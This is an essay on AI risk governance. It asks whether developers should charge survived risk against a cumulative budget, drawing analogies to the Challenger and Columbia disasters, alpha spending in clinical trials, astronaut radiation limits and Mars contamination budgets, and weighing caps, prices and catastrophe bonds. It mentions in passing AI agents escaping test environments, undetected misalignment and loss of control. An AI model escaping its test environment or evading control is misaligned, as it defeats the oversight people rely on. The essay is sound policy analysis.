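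NASA's record of 24 shuttle flights without a loss gave very little support to its managers' estimate of the risk. Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 78.6% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% probability after those flights. Over the whole shuttle program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5%.

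The damage to the seals, however, was informative. The commission found signs of heat damage after only four of the 21 earlier launches at 61°F or warmer, but after every colder launch. Challenger lifted off at 36°F. The earlier near misses should have raised managers' estimate of the risk, but managers treated the safe landings that followed as a reason to lower it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People first explain a departure from the expected performance, then accept it, and finally treat it as normal. Vaughan found that managers had followed NASA's procedures rather than knowingly broken the rules to meet the schedule, and that each decision seemed reasonable in light of the one before. An audit of whether NASA was following its procedures in 1985 might therefore have found little wrong. Anthropic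 commissions an outside review of its policy about once a year, but that review also covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

The same thing happened with a different part in 2003, when a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank struck Columbia's wing during launch and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing seven people. The original requirements didn't allow the tank to shed debris. Investigators found that it had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and that NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem.

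Like NASA, AI developers use past success as evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that experience with earlier models suggests that severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful goals the company hasn't detected, is unlikely in the current ones. This is one of several supporting claims, which also draw on experiments and on tests of the models themselves. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

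NASA's situation differed from that of AI developers in several ways. NASA kept flying the same basic design, so its record was better evidence than an AI developer's, whose next model may work differently from the last. NASA also had written requirements, so anyone who looked could see the deviations, while many AI companies have never set a measurable limit to deviate from. After each accident, NASA stopped flying for more than two years and investigators worked out what had gone wrong, but a catastrophe of the kind considered here might leave nobody able to do the same.

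Another difference favours the AI companies. NASA waived its own launch restriction, whereas OpenAI stopped work after its agents' escapes and published what had happened. OpenAI could still come to call such incidents acceptable and carry on if they become routine, as foam loss did at NASA.

The record of Anthropic's policy also does not look much like Vaughan's account. The company defended the 2026 rewrite by pointing to its competitors, and did not claim that two years without a catastrophe had proved its models safe. Competition can gradually weaken standards even if nobody takes the lack of a catastrophe as proof of safety.

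### Telling drift from learning

A developer should relax a safeguard when it learns that the safeguard is unnecessary, so the direction of the changes is weak evidence. A careful company starts with strict standards because it knows little, and if it learned honestly, it would mostly loosen them. If it had instead set its first standards at random, it would tighten them about as often as it loosened them.

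The reasons for a change are better evidence of whether it reflects learning or drift. Learning responds to evidence about the danger itself, such as an experiment showing that a safeguard stops attacks it was expected to miss, while drift relies on the absence of disaster or the burden of compliance. By that test, Anthropic's longer testing interval is partly learning, since rushed tests can miss dangers, but a three-day delay doesn't explain why the interval had to double. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes ordinary risk management as a process in which an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular risk. A company that changes its limit while a finished model is waiting has reversed that order.

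The size of the change also matters. If the developer that lowered its estimate from 11% to 6.8% after five safe releases then chose safeguards suited to a 2% risk, it would be claiming more than its record can support.

The most useful evidence would come from a developer predicting how often a particular kind of near miss will happen, such as an agent getting out of its test environment, and letting outsiders count the incidents. Suppose it predicts a 10% chance per release, and four of the next ten releases have such an incident. If the prediction were right, a result at least that bad would occur only about 1.3% of the time. A developer that was learning would raise its estimate and tighten its safeguards, while one that was drifting would redefine the incident or point out that none of the four had done lasting harm.

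## Which other institutions charge for risk already run, and why?

None of the four AI safety frameworks compared above sets a total for cumulative risk, but other fields have had such rules for decades. The most developed rules are in drug trials, where every check of the results uses up part of the permitted chance of a wrong answer, even if the check finds nothing.

### How a drug trial spends its allowance

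A company that tests a new drug gives it to some patients, gives a placebo to others and compares the two groups. Luck alone can make the drug look good, so statisticians measure the gap between the groups in standard errors, a unit that reflects how much such gaps vary by chance. If the drug does nothing, a single comparison will favour it by more than 1.96 standard errors 2.5% of the time. Regulators commonly accept this 2.5% chance of a false positive, which statisticians call alpha.

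Clinical trials can last for years, and the people monitoring them want to check the data along the way so they can stop early if the drug clearly works. Demets and Lan warn in *Interim analysis* that repeated testing can inflate the false positive rate. With five evenly spaced looks, each using the 1.96 threshold, a useless drug would pass at least once about 7% of the time. The figure would be 11.9% for five separate trials. It is lower for a single trial because each look includes the patients from the previous one, so the results tend to be similar.

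The first methods to deal with this raised the thresholds, but they required a trial to fix its number of looks in advance. That is awkward if the monitors later decide to look more often, or if slow recruitment extends the trial. *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) removed the requirement. Before anyone sees the data, the statisticians choose a spending function, which sets how much alpha the trial may have used by the time it has collected any given share of its data. The function starts at zero and reaches the full 2.5% at the end. At each look, the statisticians set the threshold so that a useless drug's chance of first crossing a threshold at that look equals the rise in the function since the last look.

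The table shows two of their schedules for five evenly spaced looks. One spends alpha evenly and the other saves most of it for the end.

| Data collected | Even spending: alpha used so far | Result needed (standard errors) | Late spending: alpha used so far | Result needed (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 2.58 | under 0.001% | 4.90 |
| 40% | 1.0% | 2.49 | 0.04% | 3.35 |
| 60% | 1.5% | 2.41 | 0.38% | 2.68 |
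| 80% | 2.0% | 2.34 | 1.22% | 2.29 |
| 100% | 2.5% | 2.28 | 2.5% | 2.03 |

A trial on the even schedule that ends with a result of 2.1 fails, because it needed 2.28. The same result would have passed if nobody had looked before the end. The four early looks found nothing and did not change the drug or the patients, but they used up four fifths of the allowance. The late schedule uses much less of the allowance on early looks, so its final threshold is close to 1.96. The trial is then unlikely to stop very early, which Lan and DeMets think may suit trials mainly concerned with long-term effects.

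The arithmetic is the same as for a risk budget. On the even schedule, a useless drug has a 98% chance of reaching the last look without a false positive, and 0.5 points of alpha remain. The chance of a false positive at the last look, given that none has happened, can therefore be 0.5/98, or 0.51%. By the same formula, the AI developer has 0.43% left after five safe releases.

The method also allows unplanned looks. If the monitors on the even schedule add a look when half the data are in, that look can use 0.25 points, leaving the other 0.25 for the look at 60%. Each threshold depends on the looks so far, not on how many remain. This would help an AI developer, which can't know how many models it will release. But the statisticians need to know what share of the planned data they have collected, and AI development has no planned endpoint from which to calculate such a share.

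### The Bayesian objection

Suppose two companies finish their trials with identical data and a result of 2.1. One looked only at the end, so its drug passes, but the other looked five times on the even schedule, so its drug fails. Bayesian statisticians find this strange. They start with a prior, a set of probabilities for how well the drug might work, and update it according to how probable the data would be under each possibility. The monitors decided whether to continue after an early look based only on the data they saw, so their decision adds no evidence about how well the drug works. Its probability cancels out of the update, much as the chance of surviving an eruption cancels in Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow. Someone who began with no view about the size or direction of the effect should put a 98.2% probability on each drug being better than a placebo.

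Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, draws the same contrast. Conventional methods have to adjust for repeated looks because they judge a procedure by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions, while Bayesian methods judge the evidence in hand. Ji also reports the statistician Frank Harrell's argument that decision-makers need "forward-time" probabilities, not long-run error rates. The developer that treats survived risk as sunk could make the same argument about its sixth release.

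The case for the charge rests on companies' incentives rather than on the data. A company profits from approval and often has a say in when to look at the results, so without a charge it could keep testing until it succeeded. In the extreme case, Lan and DeMets's mathematical model shows that a useless drug will certainly cross any fixed threshold, however high, if someone monitors the data continuously from the first moment. Under alpha spending, each extra look uses up part of the trial's allowed false-positive probability, so a company can't improve a useless drug's chances just by looking more often.

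A Bayesian has a good answer to at least part of this. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a drug is useless or has one particular benefit, and approves it when the odds in its favour reach 40 to 1. If the drug is useless, the expected likelihood ratio in its favour stays at 1 no matter how many times the company looks at the data. The ratio can therefore reach 40 in at most one trial in forty, or 2.5%, even if the company looks every day and the regulator doesn't count the looks.

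The protection depends on the prior, however. If the company persuades the regulator to start at 4 to 1 in the drug's favour, the data only have to supply odds of 10 to 1, and a useless drug's chance of passing could be as high as 10%. With an uninformative prior, approving any drug with a 97.5% probability of working is the same as using the 1.96 threshold at every look, so a useless drug again has about a 7% chance of passing over five looks. Someone still has to restrain the company, but by checking the prior instead of counting the looks.

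American practice is moving some way towards the Bayesians. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a non-binding draft from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, one of the draft's three approaches is to set the Bayesian threshold so that the chance of a false positive stays within a limit such as 2.5%. Ji explains that a company running a trial can use other measures of performance if the FDA agrees. In either case, the company has to justify its prior, show how the design would perform in a range of scenarios and settle its criteria for success before seeing the results.

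### Where the comparison with AI holds

The two disputes have much the same structure. Someone sets a total in advance, uneventful steps count against it, and critics object that those steps make no difference to the present decision. In both, the two sides are partly answering different questions. The Bayesian asks how likely this drug is to work, and the regulator also asks how many useless drugs would be approved if every company followed this rule. Likewise, a forward-looking developer asks how dangerous the sixth model is, while a defender of the ledger asks how many series of releases would end in catastrophe if every developer decided this way.

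Trials don't use running totals for every decision. Lan and DeMets mention a proposal to consider ending a trial when the chance of eventually getting a positive result falls too low, a rule based only on the trial's prospects. So a trial can use a running total for declaring success, which the company wants, and a forward-looking rule for giving up.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Each new look at a trial addresses the same question about the same drug, but a sixth release is a new model with its own benefits and dangers. Repeated safety tests on one AI model are a closer match. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, and the developer makes a superficial change and retests it after each failure. If the results are independent, the model has a 41% chance of passing within five attempts. To keep that chance at 10%, each test has to be strict enough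 that a dangerous model passes only 2.1% of the time. The logic of alpha spending applies almost unchanged here, and failed attempts should count.

Risk figures are also much firmer in a drug trial than for an AI release. Random assignment lets statisticians calculate how often a useless drug will cross a threshold, and a company can't argue the figure down. A 2% estimate of catastrophic risk from an AI release is a judgment, usually made by the developer.

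Alpha spending covers only one trial. Bretz, Rantell and Koch's *Development of the ICH E20 Guideline on Adaptive Designs in Clinical Trials* quotes a draft international guideline that describes the common approach as limiting the chance of false positives "within a trial". The next trial gets a new allowance. If companies test twenty ineffective drugs in separate trials, the chance that at least one passes is 39.7%. Risk therefore carries forward within a trial and resets between trials, so the result depends on where one trial ends and another begins. The equivalent choice for AI is whether to count risk for each model or across a company's whole history of releases.

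### Astronauts' radiation

Radiation in space raises an astronaut's risk of cancer, which may appear decades after the flight. NASA's health standard for spaceflight limits an astronaut's total career dose to less than 600 millisieverts, a unit that weights radiation by the harm it does to the body. The total includes doses from all past spaceflights and the projected dose for the next mission. NASA calculated the limit to keep the average added risk of dying from cancer below 3%. Its earlier standard, quoted in the National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021), limited the risk itself, also to 3%.

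The same standard requires spacecraft built for stays of more than 60 days to keep the dose from cosmic rays below 1.3 millisieverts a day in open space. At that rate, a new astronaut could spend about 461 days there, and one who had already received 400 millisieverts could spend about 153.

Past doses may still cause cancer, but that can't be the whole reason for the rule. If risk rises in proportion to dose, another 200 millisieverts adds about one percentage point of risk for veterans and newcomers alike. A veteran's earlier dose is a reason for medical check-ups, but it doesn't make the next mission more dangerous. So NASA must also think there is a limit to how much risk it should ask one person to bear. It chose 3% because that is comparable to the effects of individual lifestyle factors such as smoking or lack of exercise.

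The standard's treatment of medical radiation supports this reading. NASA records doses from medical scans and biomedical research but does not count them toward the 600-millisievert limit, although they can also cause cancer. A rule meant only to limit pending harm would count them.

The standard also has limits that reset. The blood-forming organs, such as bone marrow, may receive no more than 250 milligray-equivalent in 30 days and 500 in a year, but they have no separate career limit. The heart and arteries have the same 30-day and yearly limits, plus a career limit of 1,000. Bone marrow probably has no career limit of its own because it recovers from moderate doses, and the 600-millisievert limit already covers the later risk of cancer. NASA thus uses a career total where damage lasts and a fresh allowance where the body can repair itself.

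The ledger also usefully records dose, which instruments can measure. The conversion from dose to risk is uncertain, and NASA notes that the choice of model parameters can easily change the output by 25%. It therefore plans to revise the model only if new data change the dose corresponding to a 3% risk by 30%. That keeps small scientific revisions from constantly changing how long astronauts may fly. No instrument measures exposure to AI risk, so an AI ledger would have to record estimates of the risk itself.

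### The chance of contaminating Mars

Planetary protection comes closest to the AI developer's cumulative risk budget. Scientists feared that microbes carried on spacecraft would multiply on Mars and make it impossible to tell whether the planet had life of its own. The harm would be irreversible, and one careless mission could spoil the search for every later one. In 1969 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, agreed to limit the chance of contaminating a planet to 1 in 1,000 over the whole period of biological exploration. For Mars, it defined that period as 1968 to 1988. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) recounts this history and adds that COSPAR gave each spacefaring nation a fraction of the total.

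Hall explains in *Planetary Quarantine* how the United States divided its part. (He dates the limit of 1 in 1,000 to 1964, but that year's resolution, as quoted by the National Research Council, set limits for individual spacecraft.) NASA's quarantine office split the total according to the number of flights that COSPAR expected to be capable of causing contamination, then gave each mission an allocation. Mariner 4, which flew past Mars, received 4.5 in 100,000. The two Viking launches received 1 in 10,000 each, together a fifth of the worldwide allowance. The office tended to favour orbiters and flybys over landers because accurate steering was often enough to keep them within their limits.

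NASA also kept records of completed flights. The *Fifth Quarterly Progress Report* (1971) by Exotech Systems, a NASA contractor, describes contamination logs for past missions to Venus and Mars, including Soviet ones. When scientists changed their estimates of how likely microbes were to grow on a planet, Exotech recalculated the old entries. It planned further changes once recently launched spacecraft arrived. A strict limit on total probability would have kept the original estimates, as the earlier comparison with chance constraints showed.

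It is less clear whether the logs ever reduced the risk allowed for a later mission. Hall describes allocations based on the expected number of flights, not on what earlier flights had left over, and Exotech's report gives no rule for reducing them, so the limit on the next mission may have been largely separate from the record of past risk. Exotech was also checking whether the Mariner spacecraft launched in 1971 would stay in orbit around Mars for 50 years, since a craft that fell sooner might contaminate the surface. Some missions in the logs could therefore still cause contamination after they had flown.

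*Planetary Contamination II* argued that both COSPAR's recommendations and American policy should take account of past and continuing Soviet practice. Under a strict ledger, a dirty Soviet mission would have left less of the shared total of 1 in 1,000 for everyone else, so American spacecraft would have had to be cleaner. A forward-looking planner might instead have reasoned that if Mars was probably already contaminated, there was less left to protect. If there was a 50% chance that an earlier landing had contaminated the planet, the next spacecraft could cause only half as much new risk as before, and expensive cleaning would be worth less. The two approaches differ most when the past risk was large.

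COSPAR abandoned the budget in 1984, partly because nobody could agree on what to enter. Every estimate depended on the chance that a microbe would grow on Mars, and the National Research Council says published values varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. A 1970 review recommended 1 in 10,000, while a 1978 review gave less than 1 in 10 billion for most of the Martian surface. That change alone would have cut an old entry at least a millionfold. COSPAR replaced the total with categories of mission, each with its own requirements. The 20- and 50-year limits for keeping orbiters from crashing now start again with every launch.

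### Rocket launches

American regulators license commercial space launches under a cap on expected casualties, the number of people outside the operation whom a launch would kill or seriously injure on average. The cap applies to each launch separately, so a company with a hundred safe launches gets the same allowance for its next one as a company that has never flown, and neither can carry unused allowance over to a later launch.

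Resetting the risk allowance for each launch makes sense because the danger ends soon after the rocket reaches orbit or its debris lands. The industry can also learn from a terrible accident and fly again. The public's total risk still grows with the number of launches. If every launch used its full allowance of one expected casualty per 10,000 launches, a thousand launches would carry 0.1 expected casualties, but they would also bring the benefits of a thousand launches. People who live near a launch site bear a growing share of this risk, and a cap on each launch doesn't limit it.

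### Three reasons to count

These rules count past risk for one or more of three reasons. The harm may still be pending, the same people or place may be exposed again, or a party that wants a particular result could keep trying until it gets one.

| Rule | Is earlier risk counted? | Harm still pending | Same people or place exposed again | Interest in retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha spending | Yes, within one trial | No | No | Yes |
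| Astronauts' career dose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not the main concern |
| Mars contamination, 1969–1984 | Yes in the total and the logs; effect on later missions unclear | For some missions | Yes, the same planet | Not the main concern |
| Commercial launch | No | No | Near launch sites | No |

All three reasons apply to AI to some degree, but they support different ledgers.

Pending harm is a reason to count the risk of any model that is still in use or whose weights are public or stolen. If it were the only reason, the ledger's total would fall whenever a model's risk ended. In the earlier example of models with a year of use behind them, the developer would count 2.5% for its five releases instead of 9.6%, so a sixth would fit easily within the 10% budget. A developer that retired its old models safely could keep releasing new ones indefinitely, with no limit on the total risk it had already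 run.

The case for counting repeated exposure is even stronger for AI than for spaceflight if the catastrophe would be global. NASA can send a new astronaut when a veteran reaches the exposure limit, but the public exposed to AI can't be replaced. Astronauts also choose the job, while most people have had no say in which models companies release.

If repeated exposure were the only reason to charge for past risk, the ledger would have to record the risk the public has borne instead of the risk each developer has run. A careful company that had never released anything would have no allowance left if other companies had already run as much risk as the public should bear, so the ledger would no longer give a company credit for its own restraint. Entries would also fade over the generations, since people born after a release didn't bear the risk of its launch. Like NASA's limit, such a ledger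 would need an agreed ceiling on the risk one person should bear, and no public body has set one for AI.

The concern about retesting also applies to a developer that repeats safety tests or keeps re-estimating a model's risk until it gets an acceptable figure. But a ledger based only on this concern would count tests rather than measure danger. A model that failed four tests and was never released would use up part of the allowance, although it exposed nobody to risk. A dangerous model that was tested once and released would use up no more than a harmless one tested once. Each new model would start with a full allowance, as each new drug trial does.

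Applying this reason across releases means treating a company's series of models as a single trial, in which each new model gives managers another chance to approve something they shouldn't. This is most plausible if the same managers face the same pressure each time and are likely to abandon their earlier plans. If an independent body judges every release on its merits, the developer has no test of its own to repeat, so the comparison is least plausible there.

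## When does charging for survived risk go wrong, and what could replace it?

Even if a company's releases resemble one long trial, a ledger that charges for survived risk can block a step that would make everyone safer. It can also give a different result when nothing in the world has changed. Some of these faults can be fixed while keeping the ledger, but others are reasons to consider a different method.

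### A safer replacement

Suppose a developer has recorded a cumulative risk of 9.6% against a 10% budget. Part of that total comes from an old model that carries a further 3% risk if it stays in service. A new model with a 1% risk could take over all its customers. The swap would cut the chance of a future catastrophe from 3% to 1%. If the future is worth 100 units, the swap is worth 2 units even if customers gain nothing from it. But compounding the new model's 1% risk with the recorded total brings it to 10.5%, so the developer can't release the new model and the riskier one stays in use.

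The ledger should instead charge the net change. The 9.6% combines the 6.8% the developer has already survived with the 3% it still faces. If the developer retires the old model, it never runs that 3%, so the ledger should replace the 3% with 1%. The total then falls to 7.7%. This is still a strict count of the whole series, because it includes all the risk the developer has run and will now run.

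Risk managers already use a similar rule. Ziosi and colleagues describe the principle "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a new risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. They add that AI companies tend to judge each kind of risk separately in their frameworks and often don't specify how to combine them. That makes some trade-offs hard to assess, such as a new model that is less likely to escape human control but more useful to terrorists.

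Net charging also needs safeguards. A developer should get credit for replacing an old model only if that model's risk ends, so a developer that has published the weights should get none for withdrawing its own copy. If customers were about to abandon the old model anyway, the developer should get only part of the credit. A developer could also exaggerate the danger of a model it is about to retire. Limiting the credit to what the ledger originally charged for the model's remaining use would remove most of that incentive.

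### Wrong estimates

Suppose researchers conclude that the developer's five releases each carried a 4% risk, not 2%. Restating the entries raises the ledger's total from 9.6% to 18.5%, far over the budget, although the developer has done nothing new. If all five models have closed, no later action can bring the total down. The developer couldn't even release a model with a 0.1% risk, which a gain of just over 0.1 would justify. Restating the risks as 1% each would instead cut the total to 4.9% and make room for two more releases at 2%.

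Under two of the reasons for keeping a ledger, honest mistakes in past estimates don't need correcting. A ledger that enforces a strict limit on total probability keeps the original estimates, and one that serves as a commitment device needs to correct only deliberate understatement. If the sixth model resembles the first five, its own estimate should still rise to 4%, which raises the gain needed to justify it from 2.04 to 4.17.

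However, fixed entries give developers an incentive to estimate risk too low. If a developer enters a 1% risk for each model when the true risk is 2%, its ledger shows a total risk of 9.6% after ten releases, but the true total is 18.3%. The developer's safety record is unlikely to expose the error, because the chance of five safe releases is 95.1% if each carries a 1% risk and 90.4% if each carries a 2% risk.

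Restating entries would weaken that incentive, which arises before a release, but create another afterwards. If a safety team found that an old model's true risk was 4%, reporting it would end the company's releases, so the company would have a reason not to investigate models it had already released.

The best compromise is probably for outsiders to make the original estimates and leave closed entries alone if the developer disclosed everything it knew. If it withheld evidence, they should correct the entry and add a penalty. They should always update the part of an entry that is still open, since that risk lies ahead. They could also add a margin for error, as the European Union's Code of Practice requires when companies apply risk thresholds. For example, charging 3% for each 2% release would allow three releases instead of five.

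### Latecomers

The problem is different if the 10% budget belongs to society and one company's five releases have used 9.6% of it. A second company then wants to release a model that carries a 1% risk, half that of any earlier release. The remaining budget allows a risk of at most 0.43%, so the second company can't release its model, although it has never exposed anyone to risk.

A first-come rule may also use up the budget on the releases with the least gain for their risk. Five releases with a gain of 2.5 each add 12.5 in total. If better safety methods later cut the risk per release to 0.5%, the same budget would cover 21 releases and add 52.5. But a company that waits a year to make its model safer may find that a rival has used the rest of the budget, so the rule encourages companies to hurry.

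Dividing the budget in advance prevents the rush, but nobody knows how many companies there will be. Three companies could have 3.45% each, enough for one 2% release, while ten would have only 1.05% each, too little for any. Tradeable permits would let a newcomer buy unused budget from another company, but only if some were left. Latecomers do better under a ledger that counts only open risk, because the first company's models take up less of the budget as they age.

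### Limits that start afresh

A cap per period, such as the 1% a month suggested by AI Futures Project, doesn't charge for survived risk. Suppose the developer releases a model every six months, and each carries a 2% risk, half at launch and half over two years of use. Once it has four models in service, its total risk is just under 4% a year. An annual cap of 4% would let it continue indefinitely, but a third release in the same year would exceed the cap. After twenty releases, or about ten years, cumulative risk would be 33.2%.

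The cap avoids the ledger's other faults. Retiring a dangerous model immediately frees room under the cap, old estimates don't matter, and each company has its own allowance. AI Futures Project argues that such a cap would encourage companies to withdraw a misaligned model until they had good safeguards, and to choose safer designs even if they cost more. The group also warns that a rule about near-term risk may not reward long-term safety research, that companies will press the assessors for lower figures, and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that the judgment was biased.

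Keeping to a cap can also require more delay than the year or so that Gan's scenario allows. Staying under his monthly ceiling takes 25 months of delay if safety research is half as productive as he assumes, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A regulator would then have to let the rival catch up or loosen the cap.

Measuring risk against a fixed early baseline, such as the technology of 2023, also leaves out survived risk. The comparison gets harder to run over time, because testers will have learned from later AI systems. It is also less useful for loss of control, where the main question is how the model itself behaves, not how much it helps people.

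### A price on risk

A regulator could charge for risk instead of limiting it. The AI researcher Nate Soares has suggested a charge called apocalypse insurance. Insurance that pays out after a loss is useless if nobody survives, so a developer would pay people in advance for exposing them to the risk, with no refund if all went well. In the discussion under *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Soares says he was making a theoretical point, not recommending a particular policy.

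The developer pays a charge once for each release, so the charge for the sixth is the same as for the first. If the developer counts only 40 of the 100 units at stake, its threshold for releasing is 0.82 instead of 2.04. A charge of 1.2, which is 2% of the 60 units it ignores, restores the correct threshold. The money goes to the public, so it isn't a loss to society.

A charge can also do better than a ledger when managers overestimate the benefits. In the earlier example of twenty bad releases, where pressure added 1 to every estimated gain, the ledger allowed five releases and the expected value was 97.5. A charge of 1 per release would stop all twenty, keeping the expected value at 100, and would still allow a release with a true gain of 6. But the charge fails under stronger pressure, as a penalty for exceeding a budget does. The managers would then make every release despite the charge,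 and the expected value would fall to 91.2, while the ledger would still stop them after five.

A charge based on the full harm would be enormous. One commenter started with an estimate by superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100. The commenter valued the world at twenty times its annual output, spread the payments over 77 years, and got a charge of about $100 billion a year. At the same valuation, a company would owe about $40 trillion for a single release with a 2% risk, more than twenty times what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. No company could pay that, so the charge would amount to a ban.

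Other commenters doubted that anyone could set a fair price. One pointed out that there is no data on how often AI causes an apocalypse, and that people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief have no objective figure to use. The same commenter noted that some people would refuse any payment for accepting a large risk of death, so one person could block a scheme that needed everyone's agreement. Another worried about the discretion that lawmakers would gain. A tax on something countable, such as computing power, would avoid some of these problems, but it would charge safe and dangerous uses alike. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses taxes tied to specific AI activities and lists measurement and leakage (activity moving to untaxed places) among the difficulties.

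### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Private insurers could set the price of a risk, but only for losses they can pay. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), catastrophes costing tens of billions of dollars would strain private markets. The worst cases, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, are almost uninsurable.

A government could still require insurance for part of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a mandate limited to the few most advanced developers and to specific catastrophic risks. It also suggests encouraging them to form a mutual, an insurer that its members own, as nuclear power operators did. It warns that stopping AI development altogether because no insurance was available would be a "pyrrhic victory".

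Catastrophe bonds raise the money from investors instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that a developer set up a separate legal entity to hold investors' money in safe assets, and pay them a yearly coupon. If a specified disaster happens, the entity uses some or all of the money to compensate victims, and the investors lose that amount. The article assumes an expected loss of 2% a year. Investors want several times that for such an uncertain risk, so the coupon is 10% to 14%. Five companies paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

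If a new release raised the expected loss from 2% to 4% a year, the same formula would give a coupon of 20% to 28%, and each $100 million of cover would cost an extra $10 million to $14 million a year. Survived risk would not add to next year's coupon, which depends on the loss investors expect next year.

The bond's main advantage is that investors lose their own money if they underestimate the risk. AI Frontiers suggests tying part of the coupon to an independent safety index, and adds that a bond nobody would buy at a plausible price would be a warning. But the bond prices only the covered loss, which is tiny compared with the harm from a global catastrophe. Investors also have no financial reason to care about extinction, because nobody would be left to spend the money they had saved.

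The payout also needs a trigger. A court ruling would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set level, would be faster but might not match the actual harm. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid disputes about who was responsible, but would give each developer less reason to be careful.

### When a price does better than a cap

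If a regulator knew exactly what each release was worth, a price and a cap could produce the same result. Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* that the choice between them matters because of uncertainty. A price fixes the cost of each unit but leaves the amount uncertain, and a cap does the reverse. In Weitzman's example, a rescue needs a certain number of flights, and it is better to order them directly because offering airlines a price might bring too few planes.

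Suppose a developer chooses how many percentage points of risk to run in a year. The regulator knows only that the first point is worth about 1.5 or 2.5 units to the developer, with equal probability, and that the value of an extra point falls by 0.25 for each point already taken. If each point does the public 1 unit of harm, the right amount of risk is 2 points in the first case and 6 in the second. A charge of 1 unit per point leads the developer to choose the right amount in both cases. A cap of 4 points allows 2 points too many in the first case and 2 too few in the second, losing 0.5 units in each.

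The result reverses if harm rises steeply. Suppose the fourth point costs the public 1 unit and each further point costs 0.5 more than the last. The right amounts are then 3.3 and 4.7 points. The price still leads the developer to choose 2 or 6, which loses 0.67, while the cap loses only 0.17. In general, the advantage of a price over a cap is

σ²(b − h)/(2b²),

where b is how fast the developer's gain from an extra point falls, h is how fast the public's harm from an extra point rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's uncertainty about the gain. A price is better if b is larger than h. Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, points out that uncertainty about the public's side doesn't appear in the formula. It can still lead the regulator to set either instrument at the wrong level.

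For a regulator that maximises expected value, every percentage point of risk is about equally bad, so h is close to zero and the formula favours a price. A strict 10% limit implies a very large h at the eleventh percentage point, which favours a cap.

Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, found that the slopes of marginal costs and benefits still matter when harm builds up over time. For greenhouse gases, they estimated that a price on emissions would have several times the net benefit of a quantity limit. Unlike past emissions, which stay in the atmosphere, a closed release leaves no risk behind, so survived risk gives even less reason to think that the next point of risk does more harm.

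Weitzman's formula assumes that someone can measure what the developer does, and he notes that ease of measurement can be decisive. It is hard to record how much pollution seeps from an open-pit mine, but easy to check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Similarly, an inspector might be able to tell whether a developer has the required safeguards, even if nobody can say whether its catastrophic risk is 1% or 2%.

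Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator that knows the average harm of an activity but not who causes most of it. If the regulator wants the best result in the worst case, it should set a ceiling on the activity. A uniform tax can be better if the regulator knows that those keenest on the activity tend to do less harm per unit. With AI, the company most eager to release could easily be the least careful, which favours a ceiling. Kang's ceiling would apply to the activity itself, such as the number of releases or the amount of computing power, which auditors can count.

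### Carrying forward only open risk

A ledger could also drop each entry once the model can do no more harm. If the developer released a model every six months and retired each one after two years, it would never have more than about 3.5% open risk and would never reach the 10% limit.

The limit would apply mainly to releases that developers can't undo. Two models with published weights, each carrying about a 5% risk over ten years, would bring the ledger to 9.8%, leaving room for a further risk of only about 0.3%. The developer could still release more models through its own servers if the budget were larger, but couldn't make room by withdrawing the published ones. This ledger gives developers a strong reason to keep releases reversible, but doesn't stop them from approving a long series of reversible releases one at a time.

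### Estimates that nobody can check

| Instrument | Is survived risk charged? | What it limits | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ledger | Yes | Total risk of the series | Risk of each release |
| Cap per period | No | Risk in each month or year | All risk expected in the next period |
| Fixed early baseline | No | Risk above that of a chosen year | What a model adds to the tools of that year |
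| Price on risk | Paid once, at release | Nothing directly | Risk of each release and the size of the harm |
| Catastrophe bond | No | Nothing directly | Chance of the specified disaster |
| Open-entry ledger | No | Risk still ahead | Current risk of every model that can still do harm |

All of these depend on estimates of risk that nobody can yet check. Ziosi and colleagues write that capability test results can't express risk on their own, and that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice lets companies describe a risk as "moderate" instead of giving a number, but nobody can add up "moderate" risks in a ledger or charge for them by the percentage point. AI Futures Project notes that the outside assessment METR published contained no quantitative risk estimates, which a cap on risk would need.

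If every 2% estimate should have been 4%, a developer that kept to the annual cap of 4% would really run a 7.8% risk each year for as long as it continued. The full ledger would let it run a total risk of 18.5% instead of 9.6%, but would then stop it. This hard stop is the ledger's most useful feature when estimates are poor, although it doesn't help if the developer can keep lowering its estimates as the budget runs out.

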